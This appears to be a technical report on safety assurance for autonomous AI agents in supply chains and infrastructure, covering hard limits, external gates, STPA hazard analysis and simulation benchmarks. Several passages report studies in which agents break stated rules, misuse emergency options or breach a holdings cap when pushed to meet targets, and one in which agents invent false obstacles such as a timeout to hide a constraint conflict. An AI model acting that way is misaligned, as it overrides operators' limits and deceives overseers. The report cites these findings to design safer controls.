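# Safety assurance for autonomous decision-making in logistics, infrastructure and other safety-critical operations

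## Autonomous decision-making in operations and what assurance has to show

Safety assurance for autonomous decision-making means showing, with evidence outsiders can check, that an AI system can run part of an operation without causing unacceptable harm. These operations include warehouses, freight networks, power grids, water systems and vehicle fleets. The AI system, called an *agent*, takes in data about the operation, decides what to do and does it. Some agents use large language models, which generate text and commands from written prompts. Others use different learned models, such as neural networks trained by trial and error to control machines.

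Software has advised operators for decades. A forecasting program estimates next week's demand, an optimization program proposes a delivery plan, and a person accepts, amends or ignores the result. An agent makes that final decision and carries it out. In stock replenishment, it sends the purchase order to the supplier instead of suggesting it to a buyer. In grid dispatch, which continually sets how much each power station produces, it changes the generators' output without an engineer giving the instruction. In driverless transport, it steers and brakes the vehicle.

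*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a move from advice to action and measures an agent's autonomy along six dimensions: the range of actions open to it, its power to commit the organization, how fast it acts, how people can override it, how much one decision constrains later ones, and how tight its limits are. The power to commit separates action from advice. An agent's *authority* is what it may commit the organization to without a person's approval.

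### How far agents run infrastructure today

As of late 2026, most of the AI that utilities describe in public still forecasts, ranks and recommends, but its role is growing. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study published on December 3, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find that infrastructure sectors increasingly rely on AI for their core operations. They expect AI to displace human labor gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. They note that a failed model at a bank may mean a needless fraud alert, while a failed control system at a utility can cut off power or water.

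Reports from individual utilities are more modest. The main uses described in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) are forecasting demand and ranking maintenance jobs, and uneven or unauditable outputs are holding back wider use. Robert Walton reports in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* that in New York, Consolidated Edison uses AI for customer service, inspection, mapping and early detection of failing equipment, and the New York Power Authority uses it to analyze drone data on vegetation. None of these tasks involves switching a line or a generator.

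Learned models already do narrow jobs closer to the equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine government agencies from seven countries, sorts AI uses by layer, from field devices at the bottom to business networks at the top. Some modern controllers near the bottom run small pre-trained models for load balancing or for holding a known safe state. Language models are typically used in the business layers, sometimes on data exported from the plant. This division may be changing. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. The uses listed in OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* now include real-time load management and, recently, decision-support tools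 built from several agents.

Logistics shows a similar split. In the early deployments that Dai and colleagues describe, a language model translates a planner's request into an optimization problem, which conventional software then solves. In robotized warehouses, managers set zones and priority rules and leave the routing of each robot to software. Agents have also run whole supply chains, but in simulation. Driverless taxis have far more authority than any of these, although Cummings points out in the 2025 position paper *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* that remote staff still oversee them and intervene when a car cannot decide.

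Nobody seems to have a full count of where AI is used in operations. On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days, which suggests that no such list existed. One expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to retrace an AI system's inputs, its actions and the reasons behind them. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, adds that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are extending security monitoring to it. Lee has a commercial interest in saying so because he runs Dragos, an industrial security company, but the claim fits what the regulator and the utilities report.

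### Basic terms

A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm. For an agent that dispatches power on a grid, one hazard is an overloaded line, which heats up, sags and may start a fire. A *hard limit* is a condition that no executed decision may break, such as the line's rating, which is the most power it may carry. A decision is *feasible* if it satisfies every hard limit throughout the period it affects. A schedule is therefore infeasible if it keeps every line within its rating at noon but leaves too little generation for the evening peak.

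The *operating envelope* is the range of conditions in which the system has been shown to be safe, such as air temperatures up to 35°C with at most one line out of service. *Distribution shift* is a change from the conditions in which the system was trained or tested, such as a new data center that doubles a district's load. *Tail risk* is the risk of rare outcomes with very large losses, such as a regional blackout.

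Almost every design includes the same two safeguards. A *gate* is a component outside the agent that approves, changes or rejects each proposed action before it is carried out. A *fallback* is a simple, separately verified policy that takes over when the gate blocks the agent or conditions leave the operating envelope. On a power grid, the fallback might be a cautious dispatch schedule with generous reserves.

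Safety means freedom from unacceptable physical harm to people and property. CISA and its partner agencies define security in terms of the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems. Reliability is how consistently a system does its job. A reliable system can still be unsafe, for example if an agent carries out a dangerous schedule punctually every day.

### Why good average performance is not enough

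Designers commonly train and judge a decision-maker by its average cost. In the notation of Dai and colleagues, they look for the policy θ that solves

min over θ of E[C(θ, x)], with x drawn from P₀.

Here x is one possible course of events (demand, breakdowns, weather), C is the cost of following the policy through those events, E is the average, and P₀ is the probability distribution the designer has estimated from past data. A policy can do very well on this measure and still be dangerous, because P₀ contains little information about conditions missing from the data, and any trial short enough to be practical will probably include no disaster.

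Suppose an agent saves $1,000 on every ordinary decision, but one decision in 100,000 causes a $200 million accident. Over 100,000 decisions, it saves about $100 million and loses, on average, $200 million. If the operator tests it on 10,000 decisions and failures are independent, the chance of seeing no accident is 0.99999 to the power of 10,000, or about 90%. The operator would then record $10 million in savings and no accidents, even though the agent loses more than it saves on average.

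Delay makes errors harder to see. In a warehouse, the stock at the start of tomorrow is

I(t+1) = I(t) + q(t−L) − D(t),

where I is stock, D is the day's demand, and q(t−L) is the order placed L days ago, which arrives only now. Imagine an agent that looks at the shelf and ignores goods in transit. On Monday the shelf is 500 units short, so it orders 500. Delivery takes five days. Leaving sales aside, the shelf is still 500 short on Tuesday, and the agent orders again, and so on through Friday. On Saturday the first delivery fills the gap, with 2,000 unneeded units on the way behind it. Each order looked sensible on the day, and a test that scored decisions one at a time would have passed all five.

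Such errors also spread through the supply chain. When a shop overreacts to a small change in demand, its supplier receives a larger swing in orders and the factory a larger one still, which is known as the bullwhip effect. Dai and colleagues therefore treat safety as a long-run property of the closed loop, meaning the agent together with the operation its decisions change.

Rare failures also tend to occur together. A storm raises electricity demand, brings down lines and knocks out sensors within the same hour, so multiplying their separate probabilities badly understates the risk. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue that AI built for uncertainty that can be represented statistically struggles with cascading failures and crises, and they recommend bounded autonomy for infrastructure. Grid planners reached a similar conclusion long before AI. Their standards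 require a network to withstand defined equipment failures, however well it performs on a typical day, and some studies add a second failure after operators have responded to the first. Road regulators reason in the same way. In 2025, for example, Waymo cars were recalled over a fault that could cause them to drive past stopped school buses.

### More autonomy, more structure

Dai and colleagues conclude from these difficulties that the more freedom an organization gives an agent, the more formal structure it has to build around it. They call this the *autonomy paradox*. Writing from the perspective of operations research, the mathematical study of planning and resource allocation, they describe three stages. At first, mathematical methods solve the problem and a person applies judgment to make the decision. Under partial automation, a learned model generates a proposal and mathematical checks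 certify it. Under full autonomy, engineers have to design the whole regime in advance, including the permitted actions, the limits, the alarms and the rules for handing back control.

A buyer who knows that the cold store is full before a holiday, or that a certain supplier always delivers late, corrects the software's plan even though nobody has written these facts down. An agent that commits orders by itself removes this check, so somebody has to state these facts as limits or nothing will enforce them. The agent also acts so fast that it can repeat a small error thousands of times before anyone looks.

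*Assured Autonomy* is a conceptual work and reports no experiment in which more structure made a deployed agent safer. Its authors also have a professional stake in their field having a larger role. Its most useful contribution is a list of five properties that a system must maintain while in use. The table applies them to a replenishment agent.

| Property | What somebody has to show | Example in replenishment |
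|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Executed decisions respect every hard limit, now and later | Goods on order will fit in the warehouse when they arrive |
| Robustness to shift | The system stays safe when conditions differ from those in training | Shortages stay within bounds when delivery times double |
| Detectability | Signs of trouble appear early enough to act on | An alarm sounds when orders swing much more than customer demand |
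| Recoverability | The operation can return to a safe state | A simple rule that restocks to a fixed level takes over |
| Auditability | An outsider can reconstruct what happened and why | A log records the state, the trigger, the action and the reason |

For each property, Dai and colleagues ask for a measurable signal, a response fixed in advance and a named owner to handle escalation. They would widen an agent's autonomy only when all of these are in place. By that standard, the utilities that cannot reconstruct what their AI systems did already fall short on auditability, even before they consider letting an agent act alone.

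### Keeping generative AI out, or setting it free

Cummings is much more restrictive, arguing that generative AI should have no place in any system whose failure can injure or kill until researchers can predict when it will hallucinate (produce fabricated output) and developers have access to physical test ranges. Some of the evidence is dated. Cummings cites studies in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, planned successfully in roughly 12% of attempts without substantial human help, and current models plan far better. The concern about unpredictable failure does not depend on a model's average skill, because even rare failures cannot be avoided if nobody knows which conditions cause them. Cummings also argues that human supervision is a weak remedy, because false information overwhelms operators, and under time pressure they start to follow the machine without question.

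Cummings also objects that generative models may give different outputs for the same input. Dai and colleagues reply, in effect, that this is the wrong problem to focus on, because fixed settings can make a model repeatable and it can still propose the same infeasible plan every time. They share the worry about unbounded errors, but would let a generative model propose actions as long as a separate mechanism controls what is executed. Cummings does not accept that putting a generative model inside a larger system makes it safe enough for weapons.

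Much of this disagreement depends on whether anyone can write down what "safe" means. Cummings's central example is a factory that American forces bombed in 1991, which made either baby milk or biological weapons. No gate could have used a formula to determine which. A line rating or a storage capacity is a number, and a separate program can check a proposed action against it. The objection is therefore weaker for dispatch and replenishment than for weapons, but it is strong again wherever safety depends on judgment or on data that may be wrong. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, still calls generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons, but asks for strict governance and testing of AI-enabled weapons instead of outright bans.

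Elbaum and Panter, in a 2024 *Foreign Affairs* article that Cummings quotes and rejects, argue that human control over military AI is often "more nominal than real" and that AI should work without excessive human intervention once fighting starts. Cummings also gives a more practical argument for deployment, which is that real use reveals faults that simulation misses. Developers had to collect data from cars on the road to learn how often they braked hard for objects that did not exist, a fault called phantom braking. This argument supports careful deployment, but it is a poor reason to remove the gate, which can log every rejected proposal and so add to what developers learn.

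A better argument for loosening the limits is that checks cause losses of their own and prevent fewer accidents as models improve. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms can cause needless downtime and distract operators. Suppose we add a gate to the earlier agent that fails once in 100,000 decisions. The gate has a *false-rejection rate* (the share of safe proposals it rejects) of 1% and an *unsafe-approval rate* (the share of unsafe proposals it approves) of 10%. Over 100,000 decisions, it discards about 1,000 good proposals, worth $1 million, and prevents an average of 0.9 accidents, saving $180 million. The gate loses more money than it saves only when the agent fails less than about once in 18 million decisions. A model might become that reliable, but proving it by trial alone would take tens of millions of representative decisions without an accident.

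## Setting hazards, hard limits and the agent's authority

Before anyone can test an agent or build a gate for it, someone has to decide which outcomes are unacceptable and which decisions could cause them. In an invented example, a medical distribution center supplies hospitals with one drug. Every morning an agent decides how many units to order, and the order arrives five days later. The hospitals' daily demand averages 100 units, with a standard deviation of 20, and is independent from day to day. The loading dock can receive up to 180 units a day. The *stock position*, which is stock on hand plus units on order, may not exceed 1,200, and 150 units must always remain on the shelf as a reserve.

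The center's fallback rule is to order enough each morning to bring the stock position up to 900. An order placed on Monday morning arrives on Saturday morning. By Saturday evening, everything in Monday's stock position has arrived, but nothing ordered after Monday has. Saturday's closing stock is therefore 900 minus the demand for the six days from Monday to Saturday. Six-day demand has a mean of 6 × 100 = 600 and a standard deviation of 20 × √6, or about 49. The reserve stays intact as long as six-day demand is no more than 750, which is about three standard deviations above the mean. If demand is normally distributed, 900 is therefore enough on all but about 0.1% of days.

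### From losses to unsafe orders

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding how a system's decisions could cause harm. It treats safety as a problem of control, because accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides the work into four steps: define the losses and hazards, model who controls what, identify unsafe control actions, and explain how each could occur.

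A *loss* is harm to something that the people affected value. Analysts find losses by asking what each group wants from the system and inverting the answer. Patients want treatment, so one loss is a patient who goes without the drug. The center's owner wants usable stock, so another is a spoiled delivery. The main hazard is a stock-out, and a second is a delivery that the center cannot unload or store. "The supplier is late" is not a hazard because it is a cause of a stock-out and lies partly outside the center's control. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and avoiding the word "unsafe", since a hazard has to specify what unsafe means.

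The second step is to draw the control loop. The agent is the controller, the purchase order is its control action, and the supplier, dock and shelves make up the process it controls. Stock counts and delivery notices are the feedback. The agent uses them to form a picture of the center, called a process model, which may be wrong.

Analysts then examine the control action in four ways, each of which gives a constraint on the agent when inverted.

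| How an order can be unsafe | Example at the center | Hazard | Constraint on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does not order | No order when the stock position is 850 | Stock-out | Order enough to reach at least 900 |
| The agent orders when it should not, or orders the wrong amount | 150 units when the stock position is already 1,100 | Too much to store | Never take the stock position above 1,200 |
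| The order is early, late or out of sequence | The order misses the supplier's cut-off and arrives a day late | Stock-out | Send the order before the cut-off |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | A standing order continues after demand has fallen | Too much to store | End the standing order when demand falls |

The last row applies only to actions with a duration, so it is unnecessary if the agent may place only single orders. Each entry has to name the circumstances that make the action dangerous, because ordering 150 units is harmless on most days. Analysts list an unsafe action even when a safeguard against it already exists, since the safeguard may fail.

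The fourth step is to look for causes. The agent might fail to order because its process model still includes a delivery that the supplier canceled. The supplier might also lose an order that the agent placed correctly. The first cause calls for better feedback about deliveries and the second for a confirmation from the supplier, and neither requires a better model.

STPA produces no probabilities, so numerical reliability targets have to come from other sources, mainly functional-safety standards. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) also warns that the quality of STPA results can vary widely with the analysts' expertise.

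### Turning hazards into limits a machine can check

A system-level constraint restates a hazard as a requirement that prevents it. For the hazard "the center runs out of the drug," the constraint could be "the center must keep at least 150 units on the shelf." Engineers can also write constraints for when prevention fails, for example that if stock falls below this reserve, staff must find out the same day and start rationing.

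A program can check such a sentence only after somebody has expressed it in quantities that are available when the agent decides. Let I be the stock on hand in the morning, O the units already on order and q the agent's proposed order. The storage limit is then

I + O + q ≤ 1,200.

The dock limit is q ≤ 180 if each day's order arrives as a separate delivery. The order must also be a whole number of units, zero or more.

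The reserve is harder to express because it depends on future demand. Designers have to choose how much demand the reserve must withstand, which here is 750 units over six days. The limit becomes

I + O + q − 750 ≥ 150,

which means that the stock position after ordering must be at least 900. Today's order cannot change the stock on earlier days, which earlier orders have already determined. The fallback aims for the lowest stock position that satisfies this limit, while the agent may choose anything from 900 to 1,200.

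The choice of 750 also defines part of the operating envelope. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend recording such conditions in a contract that lists what a component assumes about its surroundings and what its outputs should satisfy in return. The center's contract would assume that:

- six-day demand is at most 750 units;
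- demand on any one day is at most 180 units, so that a single order can restore the stock position;
- every order arrives complete after five days;
- the stock record matches the usable units on the shelf.

The result is sensitive to the third assumption. If deliveries took six days instead of five, the 900 units would have to cover seven days of demand, with a mean of 700 and a standard deviation of 53. Closing stock would fall below the reserve on about 17% of days. The result also depends on demand being independent from day to day. In the extreme case where demand on all six days rose and fell together, as it might in an epidemic, the standard deviation of six-day demand would be 120, and closing stock would fall below the reserve on about 11% of days.

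### Why prompts and penalties do not enforce limits

Dai and colleagues distinguish structural constraints from semantic ones. *Structural constraints* determine whether a decision can work at all, and they must hold throughout execution. They include balance (tomorrow's stock equals today's stock plus arrivals minus demand), capacity, and integrality (some quantities must be whole numbers). An agent that ignores balance, for example, plans with goods that do not exist. *Semantic constraints* express preferences about outputs, such as a polite message to the supplier or a clear explanation of the order, and ignoring them makes the decision worse.

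Power balance is especially difficult because it depends on many numbers at once. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on setting generator outputs and voltages for standard test grids. On a grid with 14 connection points, one model with 8 billion parameters kept every generator and almost 99% of voltages within range, but power balanced at only 7.5% of the connection points. After training that rewarded the model for satisfying constraints, that figure fell to about 6% on the same grid. Much larger models may do better, but the result shows why a gate that checks each number only against its own range can pass an impossible plan.

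A language model may break limits stated in its prompt because it cannot find a decision that satisfies all of them. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models of early 2026 on 200 planning problems, with every constraint spelled out and no optimization software. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, produced a feasible answer, one that met every constraint, to 65% of the problems. The models' feasible answers averaged 89% to 96% of the best possible value. Newer models are stronger and a deployed agent can call a solver, so 65% is a poor guide to current performance. The results still show that a plan can look sensible and economical while breaking a limit that the model was given.

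A model can also understand a rule and break it anyway. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) placed 12 open models in simulated workplaces and gave them tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule. The correct response was to stop and report. When the models were told to keep going until the task was done, and were sent back to work if they stopped, they broke 8.5% of the rules stated by the user and 43.6% of the rules in an internal document. In almost all the violations of document rules, the rule had already appeared on the agent's screen. Individual models' violation rates for document rules ranged from 1% to almost 90%, so the choice of model matters a great deal. But even an 8.5% violation rate would be far too high for a storage limit or a line rating, and real operating rules are often in manuals, which are more like the internal documents than the user's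 instructions.

Developers who train their own agent often use a *penalty term* instead. The agent learns to minimize

f(x) + c·g(x),

where x is the decision, f is its operating cost, g is the quantity that the limit restricts, and c is a fixed price on that quantity. Suppose training charges the agent $2 for each unit in its stock position, and the supplier then offers a discount of $3 a unit. Each extra unit now gains $1, including the 1,201st. A charge of $4 would remove the gain, but the agent would also hold less stock on ordinary days.

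In some problems, no penalty weight leads the agent to the right answer. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a small example in which the task is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε is a limit between 0 and 1. The right answer is the point where sin x equals ε. With a penalty of weight c, the agent minimizes cos x + c·sin x. This curve bends downward, so its lowest point is always at one end of the range, and no value of c gives the right answer. If c is below 1, the agent chooses π/2, where sin x is 1 and the limit is broken. If c is above 1, it chooses 0, which respects the limit but makes cos x as large as possible.

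Ramirez and colleagues accept using penalties to express preferences. For requirements, they recommend methods that take the limit as an input, for example by raising the penalty during training whenever the agent exceeds that limit. This solves their example, but they acknowledge that a model that meets a constraint on its training data may break it on new data. Good prompts and constrained training can therefore reduce the number of bad proposals, but a gate outside the agent has to enforce the limits.

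### Writing down the agent's authority

Hard limits apply to everyone, including the human buyer, whereas authority concerns the agent alone. The six dimensions of autonomy proposed by Dai and colleagues make a useful checklist for it. They provide no scale for any of them, so each organization has to choose its own settings. The center might choose these:

| Dimension | What it covers | Setting at the center |
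|---|---|---|
| Action scope | Which actions the agent can take | One order a day, for one drug, from one supplier; no rush orders |
| Commitment authority | What it can commit without approval | Up to 150 units; a buyer must approve 151 to 180 |
| Latency | How soon a decision takes effect | The order waits two hours before it goes to the supplier |
| Override structure | Who can stop or replace a decision | The duty buyer can cancel an order during the wait or switch to the fallback; the agent cannot reverse either |
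| Coupling over time | How far a decision restricts later ones | The center cannot cancel an order once it has gone out, so every check counts all open orders |
| Guardrail tightness | How strictly limits confine the agent | The gate rejects any breach of a hard limit, and a buyer cannot approve one |

The 150-unit threshold keeps the buyer's workload small. If the agent's orders roughly follow daily demand, about 0.6% of them, or two a year, will exceed 150. People who are asked for approval too often get used to clicking "yes." For this reason, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, sort an agent's actions into four groups: those it may never take, those it must take, those it may take freely, and those a person has to confirm. At the center, the agent may never order 200 units, must restore the stock position to 900, may freely place an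 ordinary order of 110, and needs a person to confirm an order of 170. Doshi and colleagues tested their approach on a formal model of a calendar assistant. A program searched all sequences of actions up to a fixed length and found leaks of private data only when the rules were absent. They had not yet built the component that would enforce such rules on a working agent.

The ban on rush orders reflects another finding from *Unfinished-Bench*. In a sample of violations that Lee and colleagues examined, the agent most often broke the rules by using an emergency option after the normal path was blocked, even though the conditions for using it did not apply. Removing the agent's access to such an option prevents this misuse.

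### How limits go wrong

A gate can enforce every limit and still allow an accident if the analysts missed a hazard. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a team that applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after the aircraft had been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear handovers between the network and people, and these issues led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. This is a single case, and it does not show how many issues the team missed. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe action provably complete, but that completeness covers the ways an action can be unsafe, not the list of hazards.

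An unsafe action that matches no hazard on the list suggests that a hazard is missing. Suppose an analyst at the center writes, "The agent orders units that expire within a week." This is a bad order, but it need not cause a stock-out or fill the store. The missing hazard is that the center sends expired drugs to hospitals. Language models can help draft such lists, but these tools bring hazards of their own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI-assisted safety tools and identifies hazards such as a report issued with unresolved validation errors.

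Limits can also conflict. If the center's managers raised the reserve from 150 to 500, the stock position would have to be at least 750 + 500 = 1,250, which the storage limit never allows. Other conflicts appear only in certain states. Suppose hospitals take 250 units in one day and the stock position falls from 900 to 650. The reserve limit now requires an order of at least 250, but the dock allows only 180. Optimization software can find such a conflict by computing an *irreducible infeasible subsystem*, a set of limits that cannot all hold together but could if any one of them were dropped. Here the set is the reserve and dock limits. People have to decide in advance which limit to relax. The dock cannot take more than 180 units, so the sensible rule is to order 180 and alert the buyer.

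If nobody makes that decision, the agent may make it badly. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) reports that agents given constraints they cannot jointly satisfy sometimes invent an outside obstacle, such as a system timeout, instead of disclosing the conflict. A performance target can conflict with a limit just as a second limit can. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), Ling, Han and Wang had eight models manage simulated investments with a cap on holdings in any one asset. All eight stayed within the cap for the first ten periods. The researchers then raised the profit target beyond what any permitted trade could achieve, and the models broke the cap in 87.5% of cases on average over the next ten. In matched runs where the target stayed the same, they never broke it. A manager who sets a cost target for the center's agent should therefore check that some permitted ordering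 plan can meet it.

Finally, a limit may restrict the wrong variable. If the center applied its storage limit only to stock on hand, a shelf with 400 units would appear to have plenty of room. But with five orders of 180 already on the way, the stock position would be 1,300, and a product recall that stopped all sales would leave 100 units without storage space. The dock limit has a similar weakness because it restricts the size of each order rather than the number of units arriving each day. A supplier that combined two orders of 150 would deliver 300 units in one day. It would be safer to cap the total due to arrive on each date and require the supplier to keep deliveries separate.

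The variable may also be the system's record of a condition instead of the condition itself. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a spacecraft whose computer shuts off the thrusters in mid-air because it has wrongly registered a landing. A rule that allowed shutdown "when the computer registers a landing" would have permitted this. At the center, a stock record of 400 units satisfies the reserve limit even if 300 of them have expired and the hospitals can use only 100.

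## Testing the agent in simulation and knowing what the results prove

Once the distribution center has written down the agent's limits, it can have the agent run a simulated copy of the operation before placing a real order. For each day, a simulator draws demand at random, prompts the agent for an order, schedules delivery for five days later and updates the stock record. If the agent needs ten seconds per order, a simulated year of 365 orders takes about an hour.

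One simulated year proves little, because demand differs from year to year and a language model may answer the same question differently each time. If testers replay the same year of demand 30 times, any difference between the runs comes from the agent. They also need to simulate many different years to see how the agent handles unusual demand. They should test a simple rule, such as the center's fallback, on the same years, so that differences in demand don't skew the comparison.

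Testers should count broken limits separately from bad outcomes. As long as daily demand stays at or below 180 units, the fallback never breaks a limit, but stock would still close below the reserve on roughly one day every two or three years. An agent might break a limit by leaving the stock position at 850, yet stay above the reserve because demand is low that week. Testers who looked only at stock levels would mark down the fallback and pass the agent. They should also score the agent's proposals before any gate corrects them, since the corrections would hide the agent's errors.

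### The Beer Game

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of test on the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. The four players in the supply chain are a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the first three decide how many cases of beer to order from the next company up the chain, and the factory decides how many to make. Shipments take two weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and a case that a player owes but cannot deliver costs $1. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, which is four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight after that. The players share the goal of minimizing the whole chain's total cost.

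The researchers replaced all four players with language models and compared the results with games played by more than 100 Georgia Tech students. In 20-week games, the student teams' costs averaged $3,207. The best AI setup averaged $652, or 80% less. It combined a spending cap with a weekly message telling every agent what customers had bought. The model is listed as Qwen-3 4B in the paper's text and as Qwen2.5 3B in its results table. Both are small open models.

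A few very costly games raise the students' average. The 11 games included in it cost between $696 and $8,785, with a median of $1,735, and the researchers excluded a twelfth that cost $208,920. The best student team, at $696, came within 7% of the best AI average.

To measure reliability, Long and colleagues ran a 25-week game 30 times for each setup, with identical customer demand. In the table, run-to-run variation is the standard deviation of total cost divided by its mean.

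| Setup | Mean cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Run-to-run variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending cap | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after further training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

All three models beat the students' average cost of about $6,200 over the six 25-week games that count. But GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than twice its average, even though the customers were no different. These are small models from 2025, so their exact costs are a poor guide to those of current models.

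### How small differences grow into large ones

The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns swings in orders from week to week. Long and colleagues found that orders also differ more from run to run the further a company is from the customer, which they call the *agent bullwhip*. Let q(k, t) be the order that company k places in week t, where company 1 is the retailer and company 4 the factory. For a fixed week, take the variance of this order across the 30 runs and compare neighboring companies:

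Ψ(k, t) = Var[q(k, t)] / Var[q(k−1, t)].

A ratio above 1 means orders become less predictable up the chain. With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders hardly differed between runs in week 15, while the distributor's and the factory's differed widely. The differences also grew over time within each company. They remained when the researchers held customer demand at four cases every week, so the models must have caused them.

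A simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose each company forecasts demand from the orders it receives, sets a target for its stock position and orders up to that target, but sets the target with a small random error of variance σ². An error that raises this week's order lowers next week's by the same amount, so the retailer's orders have a variance of 2σ². The wholesaler mistakes these swings for changes in demand and adds errors of its own. At each step up the chain, the inherited variance grows by a factor of at least

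Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ),

where θ is the number of weeks of demand that the target covers and λ is the weight that the forecast gives to the latest order. With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. The factory's variance is then at least 2σ² × (1 + 2.6 + 2.6² + 2.6³), or about 56σ², which is 28 times the retailer's. Language models do not follow this formula, but they work with the same delays and the same incomplete view of demand.

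A common way to make a language model's output more consistent is to run the same prompt several times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and with 100 answers per order, but the orders still varied widely and some were extreme. Voting this way removes errors that differ from one answer to the next, but these models often repeated the same errors, such as overreacting to unfilled orders or ignoring goods in transit. Also, if a model is almost equally likely to order 8 or 20, either could be the most frequent answer even among 100, and the supply chain then amplifies the difference.

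Capping each agent's total spending at twice the total customer demand worked better. For Qwen-3 4B, it lowered the average cost by 22% and the highest cost by 45%. The cap prevents panic buying but doesn't improve the agent's judgment. Its designers knew the total demand in advance, which a real company would not. At the medical center, a cap based on a normal year could block orders during an epidemic, when hospitals need the drug most.

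Further training reduced costs the most. The researchers had the model play batches of simulated games and reinforced decisions that led to lower costs than the corresponding decisions in the other games. The average cost fell by 40%, even though the evaluation used a demand pattern unlike the random demand in training. This worked only when one shared model learned from all four positions. When each company trained its own model on its own costs, the chain performed worse than with no training. Independent firms that do not share cost data would therefore struggle to match the shared model's result.

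### Beating people and losing to a simple rule

Long and colleagues compared their agents with students but not with a simple ordering rule. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, compared models current in late 2026 with such a rule. Their supply chain has a retailer, a wholesaler, an importer and an overseas factory, with a port between the factory and the importer. The simple rule, like the medical center's fallback, restocks to a fixed target each day. Another rule imitates how people usually play the Beer Game.

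| Who places the orders | Cost over 40 days in normal weather | Change in expected cost with typhoon warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 593 | −8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | +169 |
| Human-like rule | 1,284 | −6 |

In normal weather, all four models beat the human-like rule but lost to the simple one by 4% to 77%. A company that compared them only with people would have concluded that any of them was worth deploying. However, the setting favors the simple rule, because average demand never changes and the researchers tuned the rule's targets to that demand. They also ran the models with little reasoning effort and on only ten demand sequences.

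Three of the four language models ordered too much stock when warned that a port might close, even though the warning came in words, which might be expected to help a language model. On day 11, every company received a warning that a typhoon had a 50% chance of closing the port. On day 15, an update raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%. The port then closed for three days in half of all cases. In the best response tested, only the importer raised its target, by a few units, which saved a little on average. The three models ordered about two to four times as much extra stock as a rule that covers the whole expected shortage. Their retailers and wholesalers stocked up too, drawing goods away from the importer.

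The warnings raised the average cost of every model's chain. With only ten demand sequences, the increase is statistically clear only for the two Claude models, whose costs rose on all ten. Sonnet ordered fewer extra units than Opus but lost almost three times as much. It gave goods already on order at most 27% of the weight they should have had, and it ordered more during the closure, when nothing could get through. The warehouse agent that looks only at its shelf makes the same mistake. Joo and colleagues attribute between 44% and 90% of the losses to cases where the port stayed open, so a test should include false alarms as well as real emergencies.

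Some simple rules work better than others. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested two of them alongside three small models in another four-company chain. One rule passed on each order unchanged, and in normal conditions its orders varied about as much as customer demand. The other, a textbook rule that adjusts its target to recent demand, produced orders at the top of the chain with 41 times the variance of customer demand. The models' orders had 7 to 25 times the variance of customer demand at the retailer and 13 to 179 times at the top, mainly because the models tended to order nothing for a while and then a lot at once. Software that enforced limits on cash, capacity and truck size blocked at most 7 of each model's 288 decisions, which shows that an agent can stay within hard limits in almost every decision and still destabilize the chain.

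Amar also reports two problems with the tests. In the first round, 22 of the 288 requests to one model returned no usable answer. The software recorded each one as an order of zero and as a broken rule, so technical faults looked like bad decisions. When Amar repeated the games of another model, GPT-6 Luna, with the same demand, the variance ratio at the top of the chain changed from 8 to 134 in one game, although no request had failed in either run. A fire at the supplier appeared to multiply the factory's swings by six in one round but made almost no difference in the other. Three demand sequences were far too few to tell how the model responds to a fire.

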